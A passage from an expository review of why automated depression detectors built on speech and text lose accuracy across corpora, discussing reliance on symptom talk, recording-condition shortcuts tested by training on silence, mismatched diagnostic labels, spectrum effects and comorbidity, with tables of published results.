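If text models depend on talk of symptoms, they should perform worse on ordinary conversation, and the drop should be smaller for audio models. Gómez-Zaragozá, Marín-Morales and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Speech and Text Foundation Models for Depression Detection*, where they applied the same families of models to an extended version of DAIC, in English, and to DEPTALK, a corpus of casual conversation in Spanish.

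| Input | English distress interviews, F1 | Spanish casual talk, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Speech | About 0.60 | About 0.60 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The steady speech score makes some explanations for the drop in text less likely. If the Spanish participants had been harder to classify in general, or their labels noisier, the speech score should have dropped too. But the task and the language change together, so we can't tell from this comparison which one hurt the text model. A language model pretrained on Spanish may be weaker than its English counterpart. A fair test would be to record the same people, in one language, in both a distress interview and a casual conversation.

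The casual conversations may also contain textual evidence of depression. Combining text with speech gave 0.69, nine points more than speech alone. Some of that gain could be luck, because Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues compared several versions of the models and 0.69 was the best result.

### A reader of self-report or a detector of markers

Relying on symptom talk is not an error in itself, since clinicians diagnose depression largely by asking about symptoms. Ishikawa and Duke note that direct discussion of mood, sleep or suicidality is clinically meaningful. Language models also seem to use it sensibly. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024) found that the correlation between GPT-4's symptom estimates and people's self-reports was 0.18 higher on average when the text mentioned the symptom outright than when the model had to infer it.

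Dependence on talk of symptoms changes what a high score means. If the label is a PHQ-8 total and the model relies on spoken accounts of the same symptoms, it is closer to summarizing self-report than to detecting subtle markers. The obvious alternative is then the questionnaire itself, which has only eight questions. Such a model would be most likely to miss people who hide their symptoms or are never asked about them, and these are the people for whom detection from ordinary speech would be most useful. Some researchers accept this dependence and deliberately build models around questionnaire symptoms.

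The two readings make different predictions about a text model's results on new material, at least where people choose their own words.

| New material | If the model relies on symptom talk | If it relies on subtle markers in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers to neutral prompts | It flags few people, and AUROC falls towards 0.5 | AUROC stays well above 0.5, though the threshold may need to move |
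| Consultations in which everyone discusses symptoms | It flags most people, and AUROC falls | AUROC stays well above 0.5 |
| The same text read aloud by everyone | Everyone gets the same score, and AUROC is 0.5 | The same result, because the wording is fixed |

Read speech therefore can't show which interpretation is right, but it is a useful control. On the ANDROIDS reading task, where 58 of the 112 people are depressed, a text model given perfect transcripts should label everyone the same and have a macro-F1 of 0.325 or 0.341, depending on the label. A clearly higher score would have to come from reading mistakes or transcription errors. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) describes the same limit in a French autism corpus, where many transcripts are identical although the labels differ. An audio model could still succeed on such recordings if depression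 affects the voice.

Neither reading fully explains the CMDC text detector's results on other corpora. Reliance on symptom talk would explain why the detector probably flagged nobody in MODMA, which includes questions about pleasant things, but not why it flagged nobody in the PDCH consultations. Something else must have lowered the PDCH scores, such as a difference in how the doctors asked their questions or how the project transcribed the answers.

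A model reached a macro-F1 of 0.93 on ANDROIDS using only the participants' words. Symptom talk may also have contributed to this score, since patients may bring up their illness when asked about their week. Running the paired test on these transcripts, and separately scoring the passages with little symptom talk, would show how much of the score depends on such talk.

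## Test whether silence and background noise are enough

Talk of symptoms hardly affected Ishikawa and Duke's audio model, but audio models can use other shortcuts. These can include the echo of the room, the microphone's effect on the sound and the noise between sentences, such as the hum of the hospital ward in the earlier example.

### Almost perfect accuracy without speech

The starkest example comes from dementia research. In the Pitt corpus, people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. Liu, Feng and colleagues noticed in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) that detectors scored much higher on the original recordings than on the cleaned versions used in two competitions, ADReSS and ADReSSo. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's body language.) They found the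 silences from the transcript timestamps, joined each person's into one clip, and fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the clips. They kept only one recording per person, so speaker leakage cannot explain the results.

| Recordings | Whole recording, accuracy | Participant's speech, accuracy | Silence, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise removal and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
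| ADReSS | 80.7% | – | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | – | 61.3% |
| A Mandarin corpus, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |

On the original Pitt recordings, silence was a better predictor than speech. Cleaning the recordings removed most of this advantage, but the same cleaning hardly changed the results on the Mandarin corpus.

Liu, Feng and colleagues also trained a model on participants' voices and tested it on interviewers' voices, giving each interviewer the label of their participant. The model was right 83.1% of the time on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin corpus, where labelling everyone healthy would be right about 59% of the time. Interviewers may speak differently to people with dementia, but given the result on silence, the shared recording conditions are a likelier explanation.

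### How the room gets into the features

A simple model of a recording is

x = g × (h ∗ s + n)

where s is the voice, h is the combined effect of the room and the microphone, n is background noise and g is the gain, or recording volume. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here adds the echoes and strengthens or weakens some frequencies. While someone is speaking clearly, the noise is small, and on a logarithmic scale the strength of each frequency f is roughly

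log|X(f)| ≈ log|S(f)| + log|H(f)| + log g

The room, microphone and gain therefore add about the same amount to every stretch of speech. Many detectors use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which are weighted sums of such logarithms, so a change of room or microphone shifts them by a nearly constant vector. In the pauses, s is zero, so only the noise and the gain remain. The effect of recording conditions on a speech encoder's vectors is harder to write down, but the vectors retain much of this information. Classifiers can use them to identify a recording's corpus with 97.5% to 99.8% accuracy.

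Recording conditions can inflate an in-domain score only if they correlate with the label. This can happen when a project records patients and controls in separate rooms, which *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) calls "a rather common scenario". It can also happen if the project changes its equipment halfway through and records most of the patients before the change.

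Even the file format can reveal the label. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) lists the formats of 39 Spanish recordings from a clinic in Chile. Of the 21 patients' files, 16 had a low sampling rate of 11,025 Hz, compared with 2 of the 18 controls' files. A rule that labels everyone with a low-rate file a patient and everyone else a control would be right for 32 of the 39 people without using any audio. The researchers converted every file to the same rate before training, but models that received only the non-speech parts still reached an average AUROC of 0.75. The low-rate files probably came from a particular recording device, whose other characteristics remained after the conversion.

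In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) deliberately linked background noise to emotion to see how this affects a detector. They added a different noise (kitchen, park, meeting or cafeteria) to acted speech in each of four emotions, then trained a classifier on wav2vec 2.0 vectors.

| Training recordings | Accuracy with the same link between noise and emotion | Accuracy on clean speech |
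|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 59.3% |
| Noise 20 dB below the speech | 82.5% | 44.2% |
| Noise 10 dB below the speech | 94.4% | 28.2% |

With the louder noise, the classifier scored near the ceiling on recordings like those it had trained on, but near chance (25%) on the same sentences without noise. Depression detectors show the same pattern across corpora, although in this experiment the cause is known.

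Changing the microphone lowers accuracy much less when the microphone is unrelated to the label. In *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection*, Ewert, Putze and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of voice disorders on studio-quality speech, then tested them on recordings altered to simulate 20 smartphone microphones. Balanced accuracy, initially 84%, fell by about 2.6 points on average and by 12.5 points for the worst phone, which strongly weakened frequencies between 0.5 and 2 kHz. Between 7% and 10% of the predicted labels changed, mostly towards the larger class. The simulation left out room echo and background noise, so real changes of setting probably lower accuracy more. Still, a change of microphone alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.95 to chance.

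### How to run the silence test

The test is to remove the speech, train the detector on what remains, and compare its score with that of the same detector on full audio and with the score from giving everyone the same label. All three scores should use the same split of participants. If the detector trained without speech clearly beats the constant label, something in the recordings other than speech predicts the label. *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2026) comes with software that runs the test on any speech corpus.

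This test requires removing all speech, including the interviewer's, before the audio reaches an encoder. wav2vec 2.0 mixes information from the whole clip into every vector, so vectors from silent moments in a full recording still contain traces of the speech around them.

The detector used in the silence test should also be trained the same way as the one that produced the suspect score. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, ran the test on two corpora of dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. They estimated that the patients' recordings in UA-Speech were noisier by 11 dB. A classifier using wav2vec 2.0 with fixed weights classified only 58.3% of that corpus's 28 speakers correctly from non-speech, so a test with this classifier alone would have missed the problem. After fine-tuning, it classified 97.6% correctly, and a much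 older method based on MFCCs classified all of them correctly.

A good score on silence does not always mean that the corpus is faulty. Pauses contain breaths and sighs, and their length can be a real sign of depression. Speech-detection software also makes mistakes, although the results for the Spanish recordings were much the same when people marked the speech by hand.

A poor score on silence doesn't rule out differences between recordings either. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* warns that these differences may show up more in speech than in the gaps, because echo and file compression mainly alter sounds loud enough to hear.

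### The test on five clinical corpora

In *All I Hear is Noise?* (September 2026), Jouaiti and Ma applied the test to five corpora, including one on depression. They call the depression corpus DAIC-WOZ, but its 275 participants are those of E-DAIC. They trained gradient-boosting classifiers (sequences of small decision trees) separately on the first second of each recording, the non-speech parts and the full audio. They repeated this with three sets of features: eGeMAPS, wav2vec 2.0 vectors, and ComParE, a set of 6,373 acoustic measurements. They used about 80% of the speakers for training and the other 20% for testing.

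Their measure was weighted F1, which averages each class's F1 score in proportion to the class's size. The ranges below cover the three feature sets, on recordings without noise removal. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the weighted F1 from labelling everyone as the larger class, assuming the test speakers had the same class balance as the whole corpus and contributed equally.

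| Corpus | Task | First second | Silence | Full audio | Same label for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.75–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.37 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.68–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.35 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54–0.67 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.41 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.60–0.71 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.68–0.85 | Unknown |
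| E-DAIC | Depression | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66 |

TORGO clearly fails the test, as it did in 2022, though it has only 15 speakers and about three of them were in the test set. On TORGO, the eGeMAPS classifier relied most on loudness, which depends on the gain and the distance to the microphone. But the score on silence was still 0.92 after Jouaiti and Ma adjusted every recording to the same loudness. The NeuroVoz result is more surprising, because silence scored almost as high as speech even though, according to the protocol, everyone was recorded in the same surroundings with the same equipment. On MDVR-KCL, speech scored much higher than silence, which was close to chance.

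### The depression result

E-DAIC looks like NeuroVoz in the silence column, but its classes are far less equal. Here are all its scores.

| Features | First second | Silence | Full audio | First second, denoised | Silence, denoised | Full audio, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComParE | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| eGeMAPS | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

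By the corpus's own label, 66 of the 275 participants are depressed and 209 are not. Suppose a program calls everyone healthy. By the earlier formula, if s is the share of people who are not depressed, the F1 of that class is 2s / (1 + s). The other class adds nothing, so

weighted F1 = s × 2s / (1 + s) = 2s² / (1 + s)

With s = 209/275 = 0.76, this baseline is 0.656. Jouaiti and Ma do not report it, but it changes what their result means, because two of the three silence scores on the original recordings are within about a point of it, and so is one of the three scores on full audio.

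The other scores, 0.74 and 0.75, may not be above the baseline either. The test set had about 55 people, and the paper doesn't report how many were depressed. If the proportion was the same as in the whole corpus, 13 were, but a random split could easily have produced 10 or 16. Calling everyone healthy would score 0.74 with 10 depressed people and 0.59 with 16. For eGeMAPS, the nine-point gap between silence and full audio corresponds to about five people.

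The E-DAIC result therefore shows that speech added almost nothing in this set-up, but not that silence strongly predicts depression. Jouaiti and Ma kept the set-up basic because they were not trying to get the best score, and they cite a published result of 0.80 for comparison. Their classifier found little in the full audio, so the result cannot show whether a better one would rely on the background.

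In the table, the first second and the full audio have the same score to two decimal places in five of six comparisons, and differ by 0.01 in the sixth. This is odd because 84% of the recordings have no detectable speech in the first second, and the rest often have the experimenter's voice. On the other corpora, the two scores usually differ. Perhaps the classifiers made nearly the same decisions from both inputs, or perhaps the same features were used for both columns by mistake. The counts of correct and incorrect decisions would help distinguish these explanations.

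The denoised scores are also hard to interpret, because noise removal can leave traces that depend on the original noise. Amiri and colleagues cleaned their recordings with speech enhancement models before training. Their classifiers then scored 75% to 85% on test recordings cleaned the same way, far above the 59.3% achievable from speech alone, because the traces left by cleaning were still linked to emotion.

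This shortcut was also unlikely in E-DAIC because the project did not recruit patients as a separate group, so it had no obvious reason to record them somewhere else. Recording conditions could still correlate with depression if, say, the veterans sat in a different room and were more often depressed. But the risk is much greater in corpora that recruit patients and controls separately.

### Information that is present and information that is used

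A detector that also receives speech may ignore the background, even if the silence test shows that the background predicts the label. In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) used ADReSSo to separate information that a second model can recover from the encoder's vectors ("decodable") from information that changes the detector's decisions when it is changed ("used").

One study trained logistic regression to recognise Alzheimer's disease from the vectors of three encoders with fixed weights. The best encoder, HuBERT, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.87. At almost any layer, a linear model could explain about 80% of the variation in noise level from the vectors of full recordings. To test whether the detector used this information, the study added noise or echo to recordings that were not in the training data. At the first layer, added noise changed up to 51% of the detector's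 predictions and added echo 8%. Shifting the vectors inside the network in the direction that noise had moved them changed up to 42% of the predictions, and shifting them in the opposite direction had the opposite effect.

The 51% looks like the same failure as that of the two near-ceiling depression detectors, which collapsed to a single label on other corpora. About half of the 166 people in the training data had Alzheimer's disease, so a detector that gave every noisy recording the same label would change about half of its decisions. Kopar and colleagues don't say whether that happened.

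A detector can be sensitive to noise without using it as a shortcut. In the original recordings, the noise level was about the same for patients and controls (p = 0.49), so the detector could have gained little from it in-domain. Echo is a better candidate, because the controls' recordings in the training data had significantly more of it. When Kopar and colleagues added echo to recordings with speech, most of the labels that changed went from "Alzheimer's" to "healthy", as one would expect if the detector had learned to associate echo with controls. The groups did not differ significantly in echo in the official test set, so echo would have helped the detector little there.

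A researcher can measure whether a recording condition differs between the groups, whether the vectors contain it, and whether altering it changes the labels the detector assigns. A condition must meet all three criteria to inflate the in-domain score, but only the last two to cause a failure on another corpus.

### ANDROIDS, CMDC and MODMA

No one seems to have published a silence test on ANDROIDS, CMDC or MODMA, although all three compare diagnosed patients with healthy controls and the projects have not fully described how they recorded either group.

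Tao and colleagues write that they recorded ANDROIDS with a laptop microphone in the mental health centres that treat the patients. *The Relationship Between Speech Features Changes When You Get Depressed* (2023) adds that the recordings took place in consultation rooms at three centres. Neither paper reports how many patients and controls each centre recorded. If most of the controls came from one centre, its rooms and laptop would predict the label.

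The closest thing to a test is an analysis of sound quality in *Check Your Audio Data* (Burkhardt, Atmaja and colleagues, 2024). They cut the ANDROIDS interviews into 2,542 segments and used a neural network to estimate the quality of each. Patients and controls differed by 0.41 and 0.46 standard deviations on two measures of perceived quality and hardly at all on a measure of distortion. These two differences give AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.63, by the same normal approximation as for interview length. This is a modest cue, and part of it may come from the voices, since a flat or quiet voice might get a lower rating in the same room. A classifier in the same study that used only eGeMAPS acoustic features had a balanced accuracy of 0.92 on ANDROIDS, so something in the sound separates the two groups very well. The silence test would help to show whether it is the voice.

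*Efficacy of swarm-based neural networks in automated depression detection* reports that CMDC has audio of all 78 participants but video of only 45 (19 patients and 26 controls). That is 73% of the patients and 50% of the controls. If the filmed interviews were recorded in a different room or with a different microphone, the recording conditions would be weakly correlated with the label. Xia's near-ceiling CMDC detector uses only text, so the sound could affect it only through transcription errors.

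MODMA has the best documentation. *A Novel Decision Tree for Depression Recognition in Speech* (2020) lists one hospital in Lanzhou, one microphone and one sound card, which suggests that both groups were recorded with the same set-up. *MODMA dataset* describes the room as quiet and soundproof, but *A Novel Decision Tree* gives a background noise limit of 60 dB, which is about the level of ordinary conversation.

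A silence test could also explain the one clear success in Ishikawa and Duke's transfer experiments, where the audio branch of the ANDROIDS detector ranked CMDC's speakers with an AUROC of 0.768. A researcher could train the branch on ANDROIDS silences and test it on CMDC silences. An AUROC near 0.77 would mean that the two projects recorded their patients in similar conditions, or that both groups of patients breathe and pause in similar ways. An AUROC near 0.5 would make it more likely that the detector had relied on something in the voice.

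## Compare what counts as depressed and who was recruited

Two projects can record everyone in the same room with the same microphone and still label depression differently. A detector trained on one project's labels will then make errors when tested against the other's, even if it has learned only real signs of depression.

### What the label records

In DAIC, "depressed" means that a participant reported enough symptoms over the previous two weeks on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its item on suicidal thoughts. The German recordings from the 2014 AVEC challenge have scores on another self-report form, the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), according to *Predicting depression by using a novel deep learning model*. EATD uses the SDS. On any of these forms, people who play down their symptoms can end up in the non-depressed class, even if they sound depressed.

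In PDCH, a clinician rates severity on the HAMD-17. According to *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia*, a psychiatrist giving the scale asks about 14 items and rates the other three from the patient's behaviour during the interview. The score may therefore reflect slow or flat speech, which a questionnaire can't record directly.

A diagnosis is a judgement about a disorder, not a score on a scale. Under the DSM, the symptoms must also cause distress or impairment, and the clinician must consider whether a drug or another illness explains them. *Unveiling the Landscape of Clinical Depression Assessment* (2025) describes a project in which a team of two senior psychiatrists interviewed every participant before making the diagnosis.

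Papers often blur these differences. *Semi-Supervised Diseased Detection from Speech Dialogues with Multi-Level Data Modeling* (2026) calls the 30 depressed volunteers in EATD "patients diagnosed with depression", although their labels come from the SDS questionnaire. *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction* (2024) attributes the CMDC labels to the PHQ-9 and doesn't mention a diagnostic interview. CMDC probably has both, since *Uncertainty aware domain incremental learning for cross domain depression detection* describes 26 people with a diagnosis and PHQ-9 scores for severity. By contrast, *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) warns that the labels of EATD, MODMA and PDCH do not measure the same clinical construct.

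### How well the labels agree

Researchers usually check a questionnaire against a structured diagnostic interview such as the SCID, in which a trained interviewer works through the DSM criteria. *Multimodal Depression Detection Through Conversational Interactions with an Emotion-Aware Social Robot* cites a sensitivity and specificity of about 88% for a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more.

A German study by Sadeghi and colleagues compared 128 people who had a depressive disorder with 128 healthy controls. Another German study, *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2024), followed patients during and after hospital treatment for depression. The first two rows below are calculated from Sadeghi and colleagues' severity counts, which are missing one patient's score.

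| Rule for "depressed" | Study | Sensitivity against the SCID | Specificity against the SCID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 of 10 or more | Sadeghi and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | Sadeghi and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | Bauer and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 17-item Hamilton score of 8 or more | Bauer and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| QIDS-C (clinician's rating) of 6 or more | Bauer and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.61 |

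In the first row, the PHQ-8 label differs from the diagnosis for 51 of 255 people. A detector that reproduced the diagnosis perfectly would therefore have an accuracy of only 0.80 against the PHQ-8 labels.

The first two rows also show how much scores can depend on when participants fill in the form. The PHQ-9 includes all eight PHQ-8 items, so the same answers can't produce a lower total on the PHQ-9. Yet 31 controls scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 and only one did on the PHQ-9, so at least 30 must have answered the two forms differently. Participants filled in the PHQ-8 remotely before they came to the laboratory, so their mood may have changed in between, or they may have answered more carefully on one occasion. If the project used the PHQ-9 to screen controls, that would also help explain the gap.

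Diagnostic interviews also misclassify some people. *Help-seeking during 1-year follow-up in Chinese patients diagnosed with type 2 diabetes* cites a validation study in which the MINI, another structured interview, had a positive predictive value of 84.3% in Chinese patients. So about one in six people it identified as having major depression did not have it by the study's reference standard.

### One group of patients, three sets of cases

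The Hamilton scale has no single accepted cut-off. *MoodAngels* (2025) classifies a score of 17 as definite depression and 7 to 16 as possible depression, while *Using deeply time-series semantics to assess depressive symptoms* classifies 17 as mild depression. Ishikawa and Duke therefore scored PDCH at cut-offs of 8, 17 and 24.

The number of people, out of 62, that each cut-off labels as depressed is not reported, but it can be inferred from the macro-F1 scores of Xia's detector, which called everyone in PDCH "not depressed". The formula for a detector that gives everyone the same label turns its three scores into 9.02, 35.03 and 49.91 non-depressed people. All three are within rounding error of a whole number (9, 35 and 50), which would happen by chance only about once in 400 attempts. Anyone with access to the corpus can check these inferred counts against the patients' scores.

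| Hamilton cut-off | Depressed | Not depressed | Macro-F1 of a detector that is perfect at 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53 | 9 | 0.54 |
| 17 | 27 | 35 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 12 | 50 | 0.72 |

The last column shows hypothetical scores for a detector that classifies these patients perfectly at the cut-off of 17, with the same decisions scored at the other two cut-offs. A detector that was perfect at 8 would do even worse at 24, with a macro-F1 of 0.34, because 41 of the 62 people change class between those cut-offs even though their speech is the same.

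Changing the cut-off affects AUROC, which measures ranking, less than it affects macro-F1. If a detector's scores rose steadily with the Hamilton score, its AUROC would be 1 at all three cut-offs. A different cut-off can therefore explain a low macro-F1 on PDCH, but it can't explain why Xia's detector had AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.42 there.

### Twenty people with the wrong label

E-DAIC has 66 depressed participants in some papers and 86 in others because some of its yes-or-no labels don't match its questionnaire scores. *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* (2024) lists, by ID number, 20 participants who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 but are labelled "not depressed". Watawana and colleagues corrected such labels before training. Ishikawa and Duke's decisions include 86 depressed people, so they evidently used the scores. Jouaiti and Ma define depression as a PHQ-8 score of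 10 or more, as do Sadeghi and colleagues, but both papers' counts match the uncorrected labels. Sadeghi and colleagues' table has 66 depressed people, and Jouaiti and Ma count 37 in the training set, 12 in the development set and 17 in the test set, which also adds up to 66.

Fifteen of the 20 have participant numbers in the 300s and 400s, which belong to the original DAIC-WOZ participants. But DAIC-WOZ has 56 depressed participants by label and 57 by score, a difference of only one. About 14 people therefore seem to be labeled "depressed" in one release of the data and "not depressed" in the other. A detector that learned their labels from DAIC-WOZ would be marked wrong for repeating them on E-DAIC.

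The 20 errors don't look random. They all go in the same direction, and 18 of the 20 people scored between 10 and 14, according to Sadeghi and colleagues' table. Someone may have calculated the labels with another, stricter PHQ-8 rule, which requires at least five symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. Each such symptom scores at least 2, so nobody with a total below 10 can meet the rule, but many people with totals just above 10 would fail it. This is a guess, which the participants' answers to the individual items would confirm or rule out.

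A detector that perfectly identified participants with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more would have 20 false alarms and a macro-F1 of 0.91 when scored against the uncorrected labels of all 275 participants. That loss is small compared with the drops between corpora, but larger than many of the differences that papers use to rank methods.

### Patients against healthy volunteers

Even with perfect labels, a test looks more accurate when the sick people in the sample are very sick and the others are very healthy, because the two groups are easier to tell apart. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect.

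Suppose a detector estimates a person's PHQ-8 score with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 5 points. Given one person with a true score of 18 and another with 3, it ranks them correctly with probability

Φ((18 − 3) / (5 × √2)) = 0.98

For scores of 12 and 8, the same formula gives 0.71. This detector would have a near-ceiling AUROC on a corpus of pairs like the first and a mediocre one on a corpus of pairs like the second.

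Many E-DAIC participants score near the cut-off for depression. *SIGMA* notes that the project did not select participants by diagnosis, and *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* reports 67 people with scores of 5 to 9 and 43 with scores of 10 to 14. These two groups, all within about five points of the cut-off, make up 40% of the participants.

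Projects that recruit patients and healthy controls separately leave out most people with intermediate symptoms. *Multimodal Multitask Learning for Predicting Depression Severity and Suicide Risk* describes 100 patients with depression from a hospital in Taiwan and 100 non-depressed people of similar age and sex. On the Hamilton scale, 106 of the 200 had no depression, 73 had high scores, and only 21 were in between.

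MODMA seems to have the same gap between its depressed and non-depressed groups. *Exploring Acoustic Correlates of Depression and Preliminary Screening Models* reports 23 people diagnosed with major depression and 29 with no history of psychiatric illness. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* instead labels participants as depressed if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and gets the same counts. The two methods would rarely agree this closely if the corpus had many borderline cases.

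The PHQ-9 shows how large a spectrum effect can be. Its balanced accuracy is 0.92 in Sadeghi and colleagues' sample of patients and healthy controls, but 0.73 in Bauer and colleagues' sample of current and former patients. Both studies used German speakers, the same cut-off and a version of the SCID. Differences in recording conditions or model training can't explain the 19-point gap, because the PHQ-9 is a standard questionnaire. Part of the gap may have other causes, such as the way the first study screened its controls.

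Spectrum effects may also help explain the near-ceiling scores on CMDC. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) trained a language model on DAIC interviews to summarise a person's symptoms and estimate the score for each questionnaire item. It then tested the model on CMDC without retraining, after adapting the output to the PHQ-9 and adding the item on suicidal thoughts. The model's macro-F1 was 0.958, about as high as Xia's detector reached by training on CMDC itself. The model can't have learned CMDC's recording conditions or its transcribers' habits, so the patients' answers must differ from the controls' in ways related to symptoms. A detector can therefore score high on CMDC without a shortcut peculiar to that corpus, although Xia's may still have used one.

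The difference in recruitment doesn't explain every failure. CMDC and MODMA both compare patients with healthy people, so a detector that had learned this contrast on CMDC should have done well on MODMA, but Xia's detector gave everyone in MODMA the same label. It also flagged nobody as depressed in PDCH, which contains recordings of psychiatric consultations, although a detector that recognised patients in general should have flagged nearly everyone there.

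### Speech analysis in routine care

Bauer and colleagues tested speech analysis on people a clinic might want to monitor. Their 267 participants came from ten German hospitals and had a diagnosis of major depression, either current or less than six months old. Interviewers spoke to them by telephone during treatment and again 3, 6 and 12 months later, which produced 550 recordings. In 28% of these, the speaker was currently depressed according to the SCID. The non-depressed class therefore consisted of people who had recently been ill, some of whom still had symptoms.

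The researchers removed the interviewer's voice, converted the patient's speech into wav2vec 2.0 vectors and trained a linear classifier. They used ten-fold cross-validation, with no participant in both the training and test sets of a fold. Balanced accuracy was 66% (sensitivity 70%, specificity 62%) and ranged from 59% to 75% across folds.

The cut-offs on the three rating scales did better, with balanced accuracies of 73% for the Hamilton scale, 74% for the QIDS-C and 73% for the PHQ-9. Classifiers trained on the individual scale items reached 72% to 75%, and adding speech raised these figures by at most one point. The scales have an advantage because they ask about the symptoms that define the diagnosis. But a clinic would also compare speech with the scales, and Bauer and colleagues estimate that the PHQ-9 takes about five minutes.

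This result is in-domain, so a change of corpus did not lower it. The choice of participants probably explains some of the gap from 0.95, but the recordings were also harder to work with. Telephone audio at 8,000 samples a second lacks the higher frequencies. Bauer and colleagues also cite an earlier method whose balanced accuracy was 91% on laboratory speech and 72% on speech recorded in the field. Previous studies of patients during or after treatment reached 67% to 77%, but each had between 8 and 35 participants.

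A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on patients and healthy volunteers could therefore score much lower in a follow-up clinic, even if it never relied on a shortcut. A researcher can measure how much of the drop comes from the choice of participants by removing the borderline cases from the second corpus and scoring the detector again. If the AUROC recovers on the remaining people, whose depression scores are very high or very low, the detector tracks severity but can't make fine distinctions. If the AUROC stays near 0.5, the choice of participants doesn't explain the drop.

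### The same recordings with two sets of labels

Researchers who have both a diagnosis and a questionnaire score for each participant can test the effect of the label alone. Sadeghi and colleagues trained classifiers on face videos of their German participants, once with SCID diagnoses as labels and once with a PHQ-8 cut-off of 10, and tested both on E-DAIC's official test set. E-DAIC's own labels use the same PHQ-8 cut-off. The averages below cover the seven versions trained on all the German participants, each using different parts of the experiment.

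| Training labels | AUROC on E-DAIC, range | AUROC, average | Macro-F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCID diagnosis (mismatched) | 0.55–0.70 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| PHQ-8 of 10 or more (matched) | 0.57–0.69 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Matching the labels barely changed the ranking and, if anything, made the decisions worse. Three of the seven classifiers with matched labels had a macro-F1 of 0.23, the same score as classifying all 56 test participants as depressed (17/73).

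Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that a clinical diagnosis may partly make up for the mismatch because it is more reliable. That is possible, but each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.08, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction. The two rules also agree on four out of five participants, which limits how much switching between them can change the results. Such mismatched labels are therefore unlikely to make a near-perfect detector useless, at least for faces. A speech corpus with several labels per person would allow the same test on voices.

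### Other illnesses and medication

People with depression often have another disorder, and a detector may respond to that instead. In DAIC, the obvious candidate is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), because the project recruited veterans and gave everyone a PTSD questionnaire as well as the PHQ-8. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* reports a correlation of 0.84 between the two scores.

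That study used 880 combinations of language model, prompt and scoring method to rate the DAIC-WOZ interviews for depression. Only 4% of the combinations produced ratings that followed the PHQ-8 significantly more closely than they followed PTSD severity. Among people below the PHQ-8 cut-off, those with more PTSD symptoms were more likely to be rated "depressed" than their PHQ-8 scores would predict. Because the two scores are so closely related, it is impossible to tell which condition the models picked up. A detector trained on these interviews may have learned general signs of distress, some of which would be rarer in other samples. In Bauer and colleagues' sample, 42.3% of the patients had at least one other disorder, but only 3.4% had PTSD.

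When a corpus uses healthy controls with no psychiatric history, anything that comes with being a psychiatric patient can separate the classes, including anxiety, a hospital stay or medication. Some antidepressants cause drowsiness or a dry mouth, which could change the voice, and the controls would not normally be taking them. Comparing medicated and unmedicated patients with equally severe depression would give good evidence on this, but Bauer and colleagues don't report which of their patients took medication. In MODMA, the controls also had significantly more years of schooling than the depressed group.

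Researchers can reduce confounding from another illness by recruiting only people who have it. The Korean corpus in *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026) contains recordings of older people with mild cognitive impairment, which can slow speech as depression does. Because every participant has the impairment, a detector can't use its presence to predict depression, though it might still use its severity. The project assessed depression and cognition each year for three years, and 18 of the 89 participants moved into or out of the depressed class. Researchers can compare recordings of each of those 18 with and without depression, so stable differences between people, such as education, can't explain differences between the recordings.

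## Compute what class balance alone can predict

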